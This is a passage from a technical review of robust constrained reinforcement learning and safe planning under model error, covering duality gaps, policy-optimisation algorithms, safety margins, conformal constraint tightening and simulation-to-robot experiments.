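The middle policy is the best one that meets the requirement for every q, but no penalty makes it score highest. Below a penalty of 2.45, the highest score goes to "never ask", which violates the requirement, and above it to "always ask", which gives up 0.27 of reward. At exactly 2.45, these two policies tie and the middle one scores less. At the fork, by contrast, every mixture of the two routes had the same score at a penalty of 40.

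The lowest penalised optimum over all penalty weights is 1.755, so the *duality gap* is about 0.027. Ma and colleagues report a much larger gap of 21/22, but they computed it for a requirement of 1, which no policy can meet because none can guarantee more than 0.222 charging steps. The formulas are correct for smaller requirements, and a duality gap does exist, though it is small in this example.

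The worst cases for reward and for charging also cannot occur together. The middle policy charges for only 0.1 steps if q is 0.25, but it then earns 1.9, and if q is 0.75 it earns only 1.727 but charges for 0.273 steps. In any single model, reward and charging add up to 2 because the robot is always doing one or the other, whereas the robust guarantee combines the two worst cases and totals only 1.827.

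### Choosing a policy once per run

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2024) close the gap with a different kind of randomisation. In *Distributionally Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Strong Duality*, the agent draws one deterministic policy at the start of each run and follows it to the end. The guaranteed value of this mixture is the average of the policies' guaranteed values, weighted by the probability of drawing each one. Strong duality then holds if some policy stays strictly within every limit even in the worst case, a requirement called *Slater's condition*.

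In the charging example, the robot can choose "always ask" with probability 0.45 and "never ask" otherwise, drawing once at the start of each run. This guarantees 0.45 × 0.222 = 0.1 charging steps and a reward of 1.755, which equals the dual value. Ma and colleagues object that this changes the problem, since a CMDP normally lets the agent randomise at every step. The objection matters if each run has to be acceptable on its own, because this robot never charges in 55 per cent of runs. An operator who cares only about the average over many runs is no worse off.

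Zhang and colleagues find the mixture through a repeated game between two players. In each round, one player computes the best policy for the current penalty weights, and the other raises the weight on any constraint that policy violates. The result is an even mixture of the policies from all rounds. Computing the best policy for given weights is the difficult step, because the reward and each constraint have their own worst-case models. Ordinary planners do this by choosing the best action in each state from a table of values. Zhang and colleagues prove that, in general, no update rule for such a table can both allow this choice and converge to the right penalised score.

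They find an exception. Suppose each transition follows the nominal model with probability 1 − β and can go to any state with probability β, and that one of these states is a fail state, which the agent can never leave and in which it earns nothing and violates every constraint. The worst case is then always a move to the fail state, both for the reward and for every constraint. The robust problem becomes an ordinary one with discount factor γ(1 − β) instead of γ, much as an unmodelled failure acted like extra discounting earlier. This works only for constraints that require enough of something good, such as charging. For a limit on hazards, a state in which nothing more can happen would be the best case, not the worst.

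Their experiment used a simulated racing car, with constraints against driving too slowly and too close to the edge of the track. They planned with discount factors of 0.95, 0.925 and 0.90, where 0.95 corresponds to no robustness. They then changed the car's engine power, inertia, brakes and steering. Policies planned with smaller discount factors satisfied the constraints under more of these changes, and for some steering changes they also achieved higher reward.

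### Working without prices

Ma and colleagues keep the usual policies and drop the prices. Their algorithm, *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization* (RRPO), estimates the worst-case reward and the worst-case value of each constraint for the current policy, and then does one of three things:

- If a constraint falls short by more than a tolerance δ, RRPO changes the policy to improve that constraint.
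- If the constraints hold but the reward has dropped more than δ below a running target, it changes the policy to improve the reward.
- If everything is within tolerance, it stores the policy and sets the target to that policy's reward.

RRPO improves a quantity by multiplying the probability of each action a in state s by exp(ηQ(s, a)/(1 − γ)) and rescaling, where Q is the worst-case value of the quantity after that action and η is a step size. The duality gap does not affect RRPO because RRPO never adds reward and constraints together.

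The convergence theorem has three main conditions. The worst-case estimates must be accurate, every policy must visit every state with at least some minimum probability under its worst-case model, and the models in the set must lie close together. Let c be the largest *total variation distance* (half the L1 distance) between two models' next-state distributions. After T iterations, both the loss of reward and the violation of the constraints are at most of order 1/√T + c.

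The term c does not shrink with more computation. At the fork, models with p = 0.06 and p = 0.14 are 0.08 apart, so the theorem allows a violation on the order of 0.08 when the limit is only 0.05. Ma and colleagues left this term out of an earlier version and added it after reviewers found an error in the proof. They also acknowledge that an algorithm that plans with the nominal model alone should satisfy a similar bound, which agrees with the simulation lemma. The theorem therefore does not establish that RRPO is safer than ordinary planning, and the case for RRPO depends on experiments.

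The first experiment is a larger version of the fork. A robot can cross a grid of 4 by 6 cells by a short path close to dangerous blocks or a longer path away from them. The expected discounted cost of hitting blocks or leaving the grid must stay below 0.2. Moves always succeed in training, but the robot sometimes slips in the test. RRPO learned the longer path, while CRPO, the non-robust algorithm it is based on, learned the short one. The second experiment adds a speed limit to Mountain Car, a standard task in which a weak car has to build up speed to climb a hill. Both algorithms reached the goal under normal gravity, but RRPO broke the speed limit much less than CRPO when Ma and colleagues raised gravity by 20 per cent.

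A third experiment used HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, with a limit on energy use. A robust algorithm without constraints ran fastest but exceeded the limit. RRPO stayed within the limit and earned more reward than a robust Lagrangian method. All three experiments were small, with a few perturbations each, but their results were consistent.

### Two other routes

Kitamura and colleagues identify a second problem with prices that arises even when strong duality holds. Many planners improve a policy by small steps in the direction that most increases its score, and they can get stuck at a poor policy. In the charging example with a price of 2.2, "never ask" scores 1.78 and "always ask" scores 1.72. A planner that starts near "always ask" stays there, because asking slightly less often lowers the score through worst-case charging more than it raises it through worst-case reward. They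 prove that a policy where the planner gets stuck can be worse than the best policy by at least 3γ/(16(1 − γ)), which is 1.7 at γ = 0.9.

Their remedy, the *epigraph form*, replaces the sum with a series of yes-or-no questions. The planner sets a target for the reward and checks whether any policy meets both the target and the constraints in the worst case. In the charging example, the answer is yes for a target of 1.72 and no for 1.74. Repeatedly halving the interval between such targets leads to the optimum. To answer each question, the planner finds the requirement that the current policy misses by the most and improves the policy on that requirement alone.

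The paper originally claimed that this always finds a near-optimal policy, but an erratum withdraws the claim. The proof wrongly assumed that a player who chooses from a set of options before an opponent replies does no better when averages of those options are also allowed. Suppose the player must choose −1 or 1, and the opponent then multiplies that choice by any number from −1 to 1. The opponent can always raise the product to 1, but if the player may also choose 0, the player can hold it to 0. The erratum adds that finding a near-optimal policy is NP-hard even with (s, a)-rectangular sets, so no repair of the proof could give an efficient method for every problem unless P = NP.

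Bossens and Nitanda (2025), in *Mirror Descent Policy Optimisation for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, return to the Lagrangian. Their method alternates small changes to the policy with small adversarial changes to the transition probabilities. With exact values, they prove that the penalised score converges at a rate of 1/T. With values estimated from T samples, they give a rate of 1/T^(1/3) that also covers the reward and the constraints, so reducing the constraint violation tenfold takes a thousand times as many samples.

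They assume a form of Slater's condition in which every model has some policy that meets the limits with room to spare, and they state that this implies a zero duality gap. That is true for any single model. The charging example meets the condition, since "always ask" guarantees 0.222 charging steps, but it still has a gap when one policy must satisfy every model.

A policy with a good penalised score may also be infeasible. Bossens and Nitanda use one worst-case model for the sum of reward and penalties. With a penalty weight of 1, that sum is 1.9 in the charging example for every policy and every q, so a robot that charges enough gets the same score as one that never charges.

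The four approaches promise different things about the limits:

| Method | Bound on constraint violation | What the bound depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Shrinks towards zero with more rounds, on average over runs | One policy per run, and an exact best policy for given prices, which they can compute efficiently for sets with a fail state |
| RRPO | Order 1/√T + c | Accurate worst-case estimates and a narrow set |
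| Mirror descent | Order 1/T^(1/3) | Slater's condition for every model and the claimed zero duality gap |
| Epigraph form | None after the erratum | – |

### Checking a policy is easier than finding one

An operator does not have to rely on any of these convergence theorems to know whether a particular policy is feasible. With an (s, a)-rectangular set and a fixed policy, the worst-case cost satisfies

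C(s) = Σ_a π(a | s) [c(s, a) + γ max_{P ∈ U(s, a)} Σ_s′ P(s′) C(s′)].

This is an ordinary robust evaluation that can be repeated separately for each constraint. The worst-case model may differ between constraints, but the evaluations don't have to be combined, so there is no duality gap. If every result is within its limit, the policy is feasible for every model in the set, whichever algorithm produced it.

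The hardness result for robust CMDPs concerns finding such a policy. A search may fail to find a feasible policy even when one exists, or may find one that earns much less reward than the best, but neither failure makes the check unreliable.

### When the state is hidden

In a *robust POMDP*, the transition and observation probabilities may both be uncertain. Takayuki Osogami's *Robust Partially Observable Markov Decision Process* (2015) proves that the robust value is a convex function of the belief and uses this to extend value iteration to robust POMDPs. Soroush Saghafian's work on ambiguous POMDPs (2018) weighs the best case as well as the worst, so a designer can adjust how pessimistic the plan is.

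A planner with a set of models has a set of beliefs, because each model turns the same observations into a different belief. In the earlier example, suppose the planner knows only that the sensor misses a hazard with a probability between 0.05 and 0.20. After two clear reports, the risk of a hazard is then between 0.31 and 4.7 per cent. To keep the worst-case risk within a limit of 1 per cent, the robot needs four clear reports. If it takes exactly four readings and enters only when all are clear, it enters about 33 per cent of the time, compared with 42.5 per cent for the robot that trusted two reports. At most 0.24 per cent of its entries meet a hazard.

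The answer also depends on whether the true model stays fixed or can change at every step. After one alarm and one clear report, the worst-case risk is 64.0 per cent if the sensor's error rate stays the same. If the error rate can change between reports, the worst-case risk is 67.9 per cent, which occurs when the rate is low for the alarm and high for the clear report.

The difference is much larger when the robot can learn about its model. Sixty test readings with a known hazard in the bay would produce about 3 false clear reports from the better sensor and 12 from the worse one. This test lets the planner narrow the set if the error rate is fixed, but it is useless if nature can choose a new rate at each reading, because the sensor may be good during the test and poor afterwards. A fixed rate suits a manufacturing fault, while a changing rate suits a lens that gathers dust. The distinction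 usually does not change the best guarantee for fully observed problems with convex, rectangular sets. When states are hidden, the best guarantee can depend on this distinction and on what nature can observe before it chooses. *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs* (2026) therefore treats these problems as games in which the players may have only partial information.

Because optimal POMDP policies may need unlimited memory, many methods search only for *finite-memory* policies, which have a fixed number of internal memory states. *Robust Policy Synthesis for Uncertain POMDPs via Convex Optimization* (2020) does this for POMDPs whose probabilities are known only to lie within intervals. Its method looks for a policy that meets a bound on an expected reward, or on the probability of an event, for every model the intervals allow.

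*Constrained and Robust Policy Synthesis with Satisfiability-Modulo-Probabilistic-Model-Checking* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2025) gives a method for finding one policy that achieves a value of at least ν in every MDP or POMDP in a finite set. The method can also prove that no such policy exists. A logic solver fixes some of the policy's choices, and a second program computes the best value that any completion of them could reach. If that value is below ν, the solver discards all the completions at once. In one example, a beetle on a small grid sees only the colour of its cell and must reach a target from any of three starting cells. Four colours and four directions give 256 possible policies, but the number grows quickly, to about 10³² for policies with three memory states, ten observations and four actions.

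The "constraints" in the title of their paper concern the form of the policy, such as a requirement that it fit into a small decision tree. The threshold ν can still express a safety limit. If a run earns 1 for finishing without a hazard and 0 otherwise, a value of at least 0.95 in every POMDP in the set guarantees at least a 95 per cent chance of finishing without a hazard, whichever of them is used. However, the basic problem has a single threshold, so it does not cover maximizing reward within several cost limits. Heck and colleagues tested the method on a few hundred benchmarks.

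Checking a policy is easier than finding one here too. A finite-memory policy with 5 memory states, running in a POMDP with 10,000 states, forms a Markov chain with 50,000 states. For a set of 20 candidate POMDPs, an operator can compute the policy's expected cost in each candidate by solving a linear system with 50,000 unknowns, however the policy was found. For probability intervals, the robust evaluation above works on the combined chain. It may overstate the worst case because it allows the probabilities to differ between memory states, but a policy that passes is feasible for every POMDP in the set.

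## How large should the uncertainty set or the safety margin be?

A robust plan's guarantee holds only if the uncertainty set contains the true system, but a set large enough to make that nearly certain may leave no useful plan. An operator can instead keep the nominal model and plan against a stricter limit than the real one. The difference between the two limits is the *safety margin*, and a margin large enough to cover the model's error may also leave no useful plan.

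### What a margin guarantees and what it costs

If every policy's expected cost in the model is within B of its expected cost in the true system, then a plan with a modelled expected cost of at most d − B has a true expected cost of at most d.

To find the price of this guarantee, let π* be the best policy that meets the limit in the true system. Its modelled cost may be as high as d + B, so a planner that accepts only d − B may reject it. Suppose some cautious policy has a modelled cost of d − ζ. Following the cautious policy on a fraction α of runs and π* on the rest has a modelled cost of at most

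(1 − α)(d + B) + α(d − ζ) = d + B − α(B + ζ).

This equals d − B when α = 2B/(B + ζ), which is a valid fraction as long as ζ is at least B. If all values lie between 0 and V_max, the mixture earns at most αV_max less than π* in the model. The tightened plan earns at least as much there as the mixture, because the planner could have chosen a policy with the same occupancy measure. Finally, the rewards of π* and of the tightened plan may each differ by up to B_r between the model and the true system. The tightened plan therefore loses at most

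2B_r + 2B V_max/(B + ζ)

compared with the true constrained optimum. Aggarwal and colleagues use the same kind of mixture for the case without model error. They show that a margin of Δ lowers the best average reward per step by at most 2Δ/ζ when rewards lie between 0 and 1. Their argument in fact gives Δ/ζ, since two average rewards in that range can differ by at most 1.

If the planner knows only that ε_T = 0.02 about the error, the worst-case B at γ = 0.9 is 0.83 out of a possible 10. With a limit of 5 and a policy that has no modelled cost, the loss in return is at most 4.5. With a limit of 1, the bound on this loss is useless because it exceeds 10, the largest loss possible. At γ = 0.99, B is 49.7 out of a possible 100. No policy can meet the tightened limit unless the real limit is at least 49.7, which would allow a collision on about half of all steps.

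A margin that covers every policy can also be much larger than the chosen plan needs. At the fork, suppose p is between 0.06 and 0.14. Always taking the shortcut could then cost 0.04 more than the model predicts, so B = 0.04. Subtracting this margin leaves the planner a limit of 0.01, so it takes the shortcut on 10 per cent of trips and earns 6.4. With the same information, the robust plan takes the shortcut on 36 per cent of trips and earns 7.43. Its cost can exceed the model's prediction by at most 0.0143, and a margin of that size would have produced the same plan.

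### Letting test data set the size

Even ε_T = 0.02 takes a lot of data to achieve. Aggarwal and colleagues cite a standard bound for estimating a distribution over m outcomes from n observations. With probability at least 1 − δ, the L1 error is at most √(m ln(2/δ)/n). For 95 per cent confidence in an error of at most 0.02, the modeller needs about 18,000 observations of a single action in a single state if there are two outcomes, and 92,000 if there are ten.

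The operator can do better at the fork by putting a confidence limit directly on the hazard probability. Suppose the robot meets 10 hazards in 100 test trips. The one-sided 95 per cent upper limit is the value of p at which 10 or fewer hazards would occur only 5 per cent of the time, which is about 0.164. The planner uses this value in place of 0.10, so it allows the shortcut on 0.05/0.164, or about 30 per cent, of trips. More data with the same hazard rate bring the plan closer to the optimum of 8:

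| Test trips | Hazards | Upper limit on p | Shortcut rate | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.164 | 30% | 7.22 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.117 | 43% | 7.71 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.105 | 48% | 7.90 |

The 95 per cent describes how often this procedure works. If many operators each ran 100 test trips and planned with their own upper limit, at most 5 per cent of them would get an infeasible plan, whatever the true p. At p = 0.10 the figure is 2.4 per cent, because only operators who see four hazards or fewer get an upper limit below 0.10. The plain estimate gave 45 per cent. The 95 per cent is not the probability that p is below 0.164 given 10 observed hazards, because that probability would depend on a prior for p. It is also not the share of trips that are free of hazards.

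The confidence level also applies to only one estimate at a time. Suppose the planner can choose among twenty shortcuts that all have p = 0.10, each with its own 100 test trips. The chance that at least one upper limit is too low is then 38 per cent, and the planner will prefer the shortcut with the lowest upper limit. Dividing the 5 per cent error probability equally among the twenty shortcuts restores the guarantee. A shortcut with 10 hazards in its test trips then has an upper limit of about 0.21, and a robot that uses it earns 6.9.

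A robot that learns while it works can start with a large margin and reduce it. Aggarwal and colleagues set the margin to K√(ln t/t) at step t. With K = 1, it is 0.21 after 100 steps, 0.03 after 10,000 and 0.004 after a million. Their planner also keeps an L1 confidence set around its estimated transition probabilities, but plans with the most favourable model in the set, the reverse of robust planning. This leads the robot to try actions it knows little about. The margin has to make up for this optimism, so K must grow with the number of states and with the time the system can take to move between them. If K is large enough, the total cost over the whole run stays within the limit with high probability, although the robot may exceed the limit for part of the run.

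### How much more data a strict limit needs

A planner needs many more samples if its plan must stay within the limit than if the plan may exceed it by a small amount ε. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* assumes that the planner can use a simulator of the true system to sample the next state for any state and action, and finds that the number of samples rises from about SA/((1 − γ)³ε²) to about SA/((1 − γ)⁵ε²ζ²).

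The same algorithm handles both cases by moving the limit in opposite directions. When small violations are acceptable, it loosens the limit by 3ε/8, so that the true optimal policy still meets it even if the estimated model overstates that policy's cost. When no violation is acceptable, it tightens the limit by an amount proportional to ε(1 − γ)ζ. For γ = 0.9, ε = 0.5 and ζ = 1, the margin in the proof is 0.00125 on a cost that can reach 10. The extra samples make the estimates accurate enough that this small margin covers their error. A planner with less data could still meet the limit by using a larger margin, but its reward might then fall more than ε below the optimum.

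The margin depends on ζ, which is unknown in advance. The planner can estimate ζ to within a factor of two with about SA/((1 − γ)³ζ²) more samples.

A real robot can sample a state only after reaching it. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* shows that this restriction does not change the orders of magnitude. For a strict limit and episodes of H steps, the margin is ζε/(2H), which lowers the best reward by at most ε/2 per episode. Only the final policy is guaranteed to stay within the limit, and it runs a randomly chosen policy from the learning phase in each episode. Some of those policies may exceed the limit, because the algorithm underestimates costs during learning to encourage exploration.

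### Measuring the margin on real runs

The bounds above allow for every possible error of a given size, including errors that never occur in practice. *Conformal prediction* is a statistical method that instead measures how wrong the predictions are on a sample of real cases. Natraj, Sinopoli and Kantaros (2026), in *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics*, use it for robots that must reach a goal without hitting obstacles:

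1. They draw calibration problems, each with its own start, goal and obstacles, from the same distribution as the problems the robot will face later.
2. For each problem, they find plans that succeed in the nominal model, run them on the true system and record the largest distance between the predicted and actual states at any step. The largest distance over all these plans is the problem's score.
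3. They sort the scores and take a high quantile as the margin q. With 100 problems and a target of 90 per cent, q is the 91st smallest score.
4. For a new problem, they enlarge the obstacles by q, shrink the goal region by q and plan with the nominal model.

The new problem's score is equally likely to take any of the 101 places among the sorted scores, so it is at most q with probability at least 91/101, or just over 90 per cent. In that case the robot stays within q of its predicted path, so it avoids the real obstacles and ends in the real goal region. This argument works for any kind of model error, but it requires at least 9 calibration problems for a target of 90 per cent and at least 999 for 99.9 per cent. With fewer, the required rank is higher than the number of scores, and the margin is infinite.

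Natraj and colleagues tested the method in simulation on two systems. The first was a Dubins vehicle, a simplified car that steers but drives at constant speed. The true vehicle was 5, 10, 15 or 20 per cent slower than the model. On a straight drive that should cover 15 units, it would fall 0.75 units short at the smallest slowdown and 3 units short at the largest. The goal region had a radius of 5 units. The second system was a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane. Its nominal model was a neural network trained on data without the random disturbances present in the true system. Each version of each system had 100 calibration problems and 100 test problems, all on maps of 25 by 25 units with five round obstacles.

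For the quadrotor, about 45 per cent of the plans from the nominal model alone failed. With conformal margins, about 20 per cent failed at a target of 30 per cent success, and none failed at a target of 90 per cent. For the Dubins vehicle, the success rate was above the target at every slowdown, and the advantage over nominal planning grew with the slowdown. However, the planner solved fewer problems as the target or the slowdown increased, because larger margins shrink both the free space and the goal. The failure rates count only problems for which the planner found a plan under the tightened constraints.

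A success rate of 80 per cent when the target was 30 suggests that the margins were much larger than necessary. One reason is that the quadrotor's score combines errors in all six state variables, so a velocity error enlarges the obstacles as much as a position error does.

The proof requires each score to be the worst over every plan that succeeds in the model, but the experiments used only ten plans per problem. A tightened plan could have a larger error than all ten, especially if the enlarged obstacles force the vehicle onto a longer route, since its lag grows with the distance it drives.

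### What a 90 per cent target covers

Natraj and colleagues stress that the guarantee is an average over problems. A robot that always succeeds on the easiest 80 per cent of problems and fails half the time on the rest meets a 90 per cent target.

The 90 per cent coverage is also an average over calibration sets. Once an operator has calibrated, the margin is fixed, and the probability that it covers a new problem may be above or below 90 per cent. If the margin is the 91st smallest of 100 calibration scores, this probability is below 90 per cent for about 45 per cent of calibration sets. The plain estimate of p had the same problem. Using the 96th smallest score reduces the 45 per cent to 2.4 per cent but makes the margin larger.

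Failures may also be more common among the problems for which the planner returns a plan. If it returns a plan for only half of all problems, and the 10 per cent with excessive errors all fall in that half, up to 20 per cent of the returned plans can fail. The experiments showed no sign of this, but the theorem does not rule it out.

### When the data no longer apply

Conformal prediction needs the new problem to be *exchangeable* with the calibration problems, meaning that every ordering of their scores is equally likely. A change in conditions breaks this assumption. Suppose 15 per cent of later trips take place on ice, where the error always exceeds the margin. A margin that covered 90 per cent of the calibration problems then covers only 76.5 per cent of trips. For robots that have to predict how other road users will move, *When Environments Shift* (2026) lists changes in traffic density,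 visibility and social norms among the reasons a planner cannot simply reuse its calibration data.

A planner can allow for a change given a limit on its size. If at most 5 per cent of the probability moves to different scores, a margin with 95 per cent coverage at calibration still covers at least 90 per cent afterwards. The 5 per cent limit is an assumption about the future, which the calibration data cannot confirm.

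The planner can also cause the mismatch by choosing states that the calibration runs never reached. *Pixels to Proofs* (2026) addresses this for a planner that uses latent states, which are learned summaries of observations. It fits an ellipsoid around most of the latent states in the calibration data and requires every state a plan might reach to stay inside it. This keeps the plan near the data, but the errors inside the ellipsoid must still be exchangeable with those at calibration. To make this more plausible, the calibration runs start from varied states and pursue varied goals.

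*Safety Beyond the Training Data* (2026) allows plans to leave the data and bounds the resulting loss of coverage. The loss is small if the planned states and controls are close to the calibration data and the distribution of errors changes gradually from one state to the next. The bound does not apply where the errors change abruptly, such as at the edge of an icy patch.

Confidence limits on p have the same weakness, as in the earlier example of test trips that all took place in summer.

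### Margins in a learned world model

A margin can also make a robot less safe if it leaves the robot without a feasible plan. Younger (2026), in *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning*, tested margins of up to half a metre with a simulated robot that had to reach a series of goals without touching hazards. The robot's *world model*, a set of neural networks, had learned from a fixed data set to predict future states, rewards and the distance to the nearest hazard. At every step, the robot planned ten steps ahead and required the predicted distance to stay above the margin. An episode ended at the first violation.

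The main planner samples many action sequences and then improves the best one using the gradients of the networks. Its results differed greatly between the two tasks. The first task has 8 hazards, and the second has 10 hazards and 10 vases that the robot must also avoid touching.

| Margin | Violations, first task | Violations, second task |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57% | 37% |
| 0.1 and 0.2 m | – | 13% |
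| 0.5 m | 7% | 43% |

On the first task, a larger margin made the robot safer but eventually less productive. Its average return peaked at 1.9 with a margin of 0.1 metres and fell to 0.6 at 0.5 metres. On the second task, the largest margin led to more violations than no margin, and to a negative average return. Each figure comes from only 30 episodes, so the 95 per cent interval is about 5 to 30 per cent for the 13 per cent figure and about 27 to 61 per cent for the 43 per cent figure. However, violations were also lowest at 0.1 or 0.2 metres on five of the six world models that Younger trained with a ten-step horizon.

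The likely reason is lack of space. With a margin of 0.5 metres, the forbidden discs around the 20 objects have a total area of about 35 square metres, more than twice the area of the region that contains the objects. On the second task, the planner chose a plan that broke the margin even in the model on 26 per cent of steps, up from 0. The robot carried out these plans anyway, because it had no fallback. The planner of Natraj and colleagues returns no plan when it finds no solution to the tightened problem. This prevents an unsafe start but doesn't help a robot that is already moving.

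With margins of at least 0.1 metres, between 93 and 98 per cent of each planner's violations came after a plan that broke the margin in the model. For the main planner, 3 per cent of the steps with such a plan were followed by a violation within ten steps, compared with 0.04 per cent of the steps with a plan that met the margin. Younger therefore suggests switching to a fallback controller when the planner finds no feasible plan.

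Younger also checked whether the gradient-based planner exploited errors in the world model more than planners that only sample. For each executed plan, he compared the predicted return with the return the robot received. All the planners overestimated the return by about 2, and the gradient-based planner did so no more than the samplers. The planners may still have exploited model errors, because the samplers also chose the best of thousands of action sequences, which could have inflated their predictions too. Part of the overestimate comes from training the value network to predict better-than-average outcomes. The comparison covers only return, so it does not show whether stronger optimisation leads to plans whose predicted distance from hazards is too large.

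## How often are constraints broken in experiments, and what reduces it?

A direct way to measure the effect of model error is to train a policy in one system until it meets a cost limit, then run it in a changed system without further training. Any increase in cost beyond chance must come from the change. In a simulator, the experimenter knows exactly what changed, such as the length of a robot's legs. On a physical robot, nobody knows all the ways it differs from the model, but the test also includes errors the experimenter did not think of.

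### Simulated robots with changed bodies

Mankowitz, Calian and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification*, ran early tests of this kind and knew of no previous work on how misspecification affects constraints. They simulated a cart that swings up a pole, a two-legged walker and a four-legged robot. They trained an ordinary constrained policy on each of ten tasks until it met the limit on average, then changed one physical property at a time. With larger changes, the policy exceeded the limit by more and collected less reward.

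Mankowitz and colleagues then trained policies to withstand such changes. After each action in the original simulator, their robust method also computed where the action would have led with two other values of the changed property. It updated its estimates with the lowest future reward and the highest future cost among the three outcomes. They compared this method with ordinary training on six tasks, using two standard learning algorithms, D4PG and DMPO. They trained each policy five times and tested it on nine or ten new values of the property. In the table, the excess is the average cost per step above the limit, or zero if the policy meets the limit. The highest possible reward is 1,000.

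| Worst case used in training for | Reward (D4PG) | Excess (D4PG) | Reward (DMPO) | Excess (DMPO) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 673 | 0.18 | 599 | 0.19 |
| Reward only | 708 | 0.17 | 686 | 0.19 |
| Cost only | 684 | 0.11 | 674 | 0.12 |
| Both | 734 | 0.10 | 752 | 0.10 |

Training for the worst-case cost reduced the excess by almost half, while training for the worst-case reward alone hardly changed it. A policy that maintains its reward when the system changes may therefore still break a limit. Even the best policies broke the limits by a large amount on average. The limits were 0.1 or 0.115 in five of the six tasks and 0.7 in the other, so an excess of 0.10 is about as large as the limit itself in most of them.

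The policies trained for both worst cases also had the highest average reward in the changed systems, so caution did not appear to reduce reward there. But these averages exclude the original system, where caution is more likely to reduce reward. In one walker task, the robust policies stayed far below the limit, which Mankowitz and colleagues take as a sign that the policies may be too cautious.

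Only 16 of the 55 test values lie within the range of the training values, and none do for the four-legged robot's shin or the walker's torso. The pole's mass was 0.1, 0.2 or 0.5 in training and ranged from 0.05 to 0.8 in testing. The four-legged robot trained with shins of up to 0.70 and was tested with shins of 0.85 to 1.2. The remaining excess therefore shows what happens when the uncertainty set is too small, not that worst-case planning fails inside the set. The set was also too small for the robot at the fork when the true hazard probability was 0.20.

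The method also has a weakness inside the range, because the robot acts only in the original simulator. Training never follows a changed robot for more than one step, so it may never visit the states that a robot with a heavier pole would reach after ten steps.

### Improving the policy in the worst case

Sun, He and colleagues (2024), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Under Model Mismatch*, object that Mankowitz and colleagues evaluate a policy in the worst case but improve it with an ordinary method. The worst-case model changes with the policy, so an update that improves the policy under the old worst-case model may not improve it under the new one.

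The Robust Constrained Policy Optimization (RCPO) algorithm repeats two steps. First, it estimates which model in the uncertainty set is worst for the current policy's reward, and looks for a better policy close to the current one. Second, it estimates which model is worst for the constraint, and moves to the nearest policy that approximately satisfies the constraint under that model.

The experiments compared RCPO with PCPO, which accounts for the constraint but plans with only the nominal model, and with robust value iteration, which plans for the worst case but ignores the constraint. Each algorithm ran five times on three small problems. In each problem, the constraint requires a minimum total of some useful quantity, so a policy breaks it by collecting too little.

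| Problem | Minimum total | RCPO | PCPO | Robust value iteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Betting on coin tosses | 2.5 | Met | Broken | Broken |
| Moving along a chain of 40 positions | 6 | Met | Met | Met |
| Crossing a frozen lake with holes | 0.7 | Met | Broken | Broken |

PCPO's results show the effect of planning with one model. The failures of robust value iteration are weak evidence about the effect of model error, because the method does not enforce the constraint in any model. It still satisfied the constraint on the chain, so the constraint was probably not binding there. That would explain why PCPO satisfied it too.

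RCPO gave up little reward in the betting problem, where it earned nearly as much as robust value iteration. The uncertainty there is large enough to turn a favourable bet into an unfavourable one. The coin lands heads with probability 0.6 in the nominal model, but the set contains all coins within a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.1, so the probability can be as low as about 0.38. However, Sun and colleagues judge these policies by the worst case within the same set that RCPO plans for. The tests can show whether RCPO solves the problem it is given, but not whether the set would contain a real system.

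A fourth test came closer to changing the system. Sun and colleagues used Gaussian noise to disturb Point Gather, a simulation in which an agent collects green apples and must limit how many red fruit it takes. RCPO met the constraint and earned much more reward than PCPO and CPO, another algorithm that plans with one model.

A theorem for RCPO also bounds how far each new policy can fall below the required minimum. The bound is too loose to explain the results, so the evidence for RCPO comes from the simulations. With γ = 0.9, two actions and a limit of 0.001 on the size of each policy change, the bound allows a shortfall of at least 95 in a total that cannot exceed 10.

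### From a simulator to a physical robot

The tests of RRPO, conformal margins, learned world models and shields described earlier also took place in simulation. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) moved constrained policies to two physical robots. One, a remote-controlled race car, had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. The other, a four-legged Unitree Go1, had to follow commands to walk and turn. The Go1 incurred a cost of 1 at every step on which any joint entered the outer part of its range, where the legs can collide with each other.

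The comparison policies used *domain randomisation*, a common way to prepare a policy for a real robot by training it in many simulators with different physical properties, such as friction or motor strength. With a constraint, the usual version requires the average cost over the simulators to stay within the limit. This is weaker than robust planning, because a policy can exceed the limit in some simulators if its cost is low in others. The real robot may also differ from every simulator.

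SPiDR adds a penalty where the simulators disagree. Under regularity conditions, As and colleagues prove that

real cost ≤ average simulated cost + [γL/(1 − γ)] × average model error,

where the model error is the Wasserstein distance between the simulated and real next-state distributions, and L is the steepest slope of the policy's real cost as a function of the state. The designer cannot measure this error without the real robot. SPiDR therefore lets several randomised simulators predict the next state, adds up the variances of their predictions for all state variables, and adds λ times this sum to the cost of the step. If three simulators predict positions of 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, the variance is 0.0067. With λ = 45, a value they used for the car, this coordinate alone adds 0.3 to the cost. The policy thus learns to avoid sharp manoeuvres whose results depend on details of the simulator.

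SPiDR in effect applies a safety margin that varies with the state and action. The margin is small for a policy that stays where the simulators agree.

Both kinds of policy met the limits in simulation. On the physical robots, over five runs with the car and ten with the walking robot, the domain-randomised policies broke the limits by a wide margin, while the SPiDR policies met them. Caution did little to reduce reward in either task. On the car, the SPiDR policies were slower but earned more, because the randomised policies often drove past the target. On the walking robot, both kinds lost a similar amount of reward in the move from simulation. The constraint result was the same when As and colleagues repeated the walking test with a different learning algorithm.

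As and colleagues also tried RAMU, a robust method from 2024, on the walking robot. It followed the commands in 12 per cent of trials and fell in the rest, while SPiDR completed every trial without falling. RAMU trained in a single simulator without domain randomisation, which they suggest is the main reason it fell, so this is not a fair test of the two ways of handling constraints.

As and colleagues call the transfer "zero-shot" because the policy never trains on the real robot, but their procedure for choosing λ does use the robot. The designer starts with a large λ and lowers it until the measured cost is close to the limit. If the starting value is large enough, the first run is safe, and the later runs only recover reward. Choosing that starting value requires knowing how wrong the simulator may be. Confirming that the final policy meets the limit would also require fresh trials.

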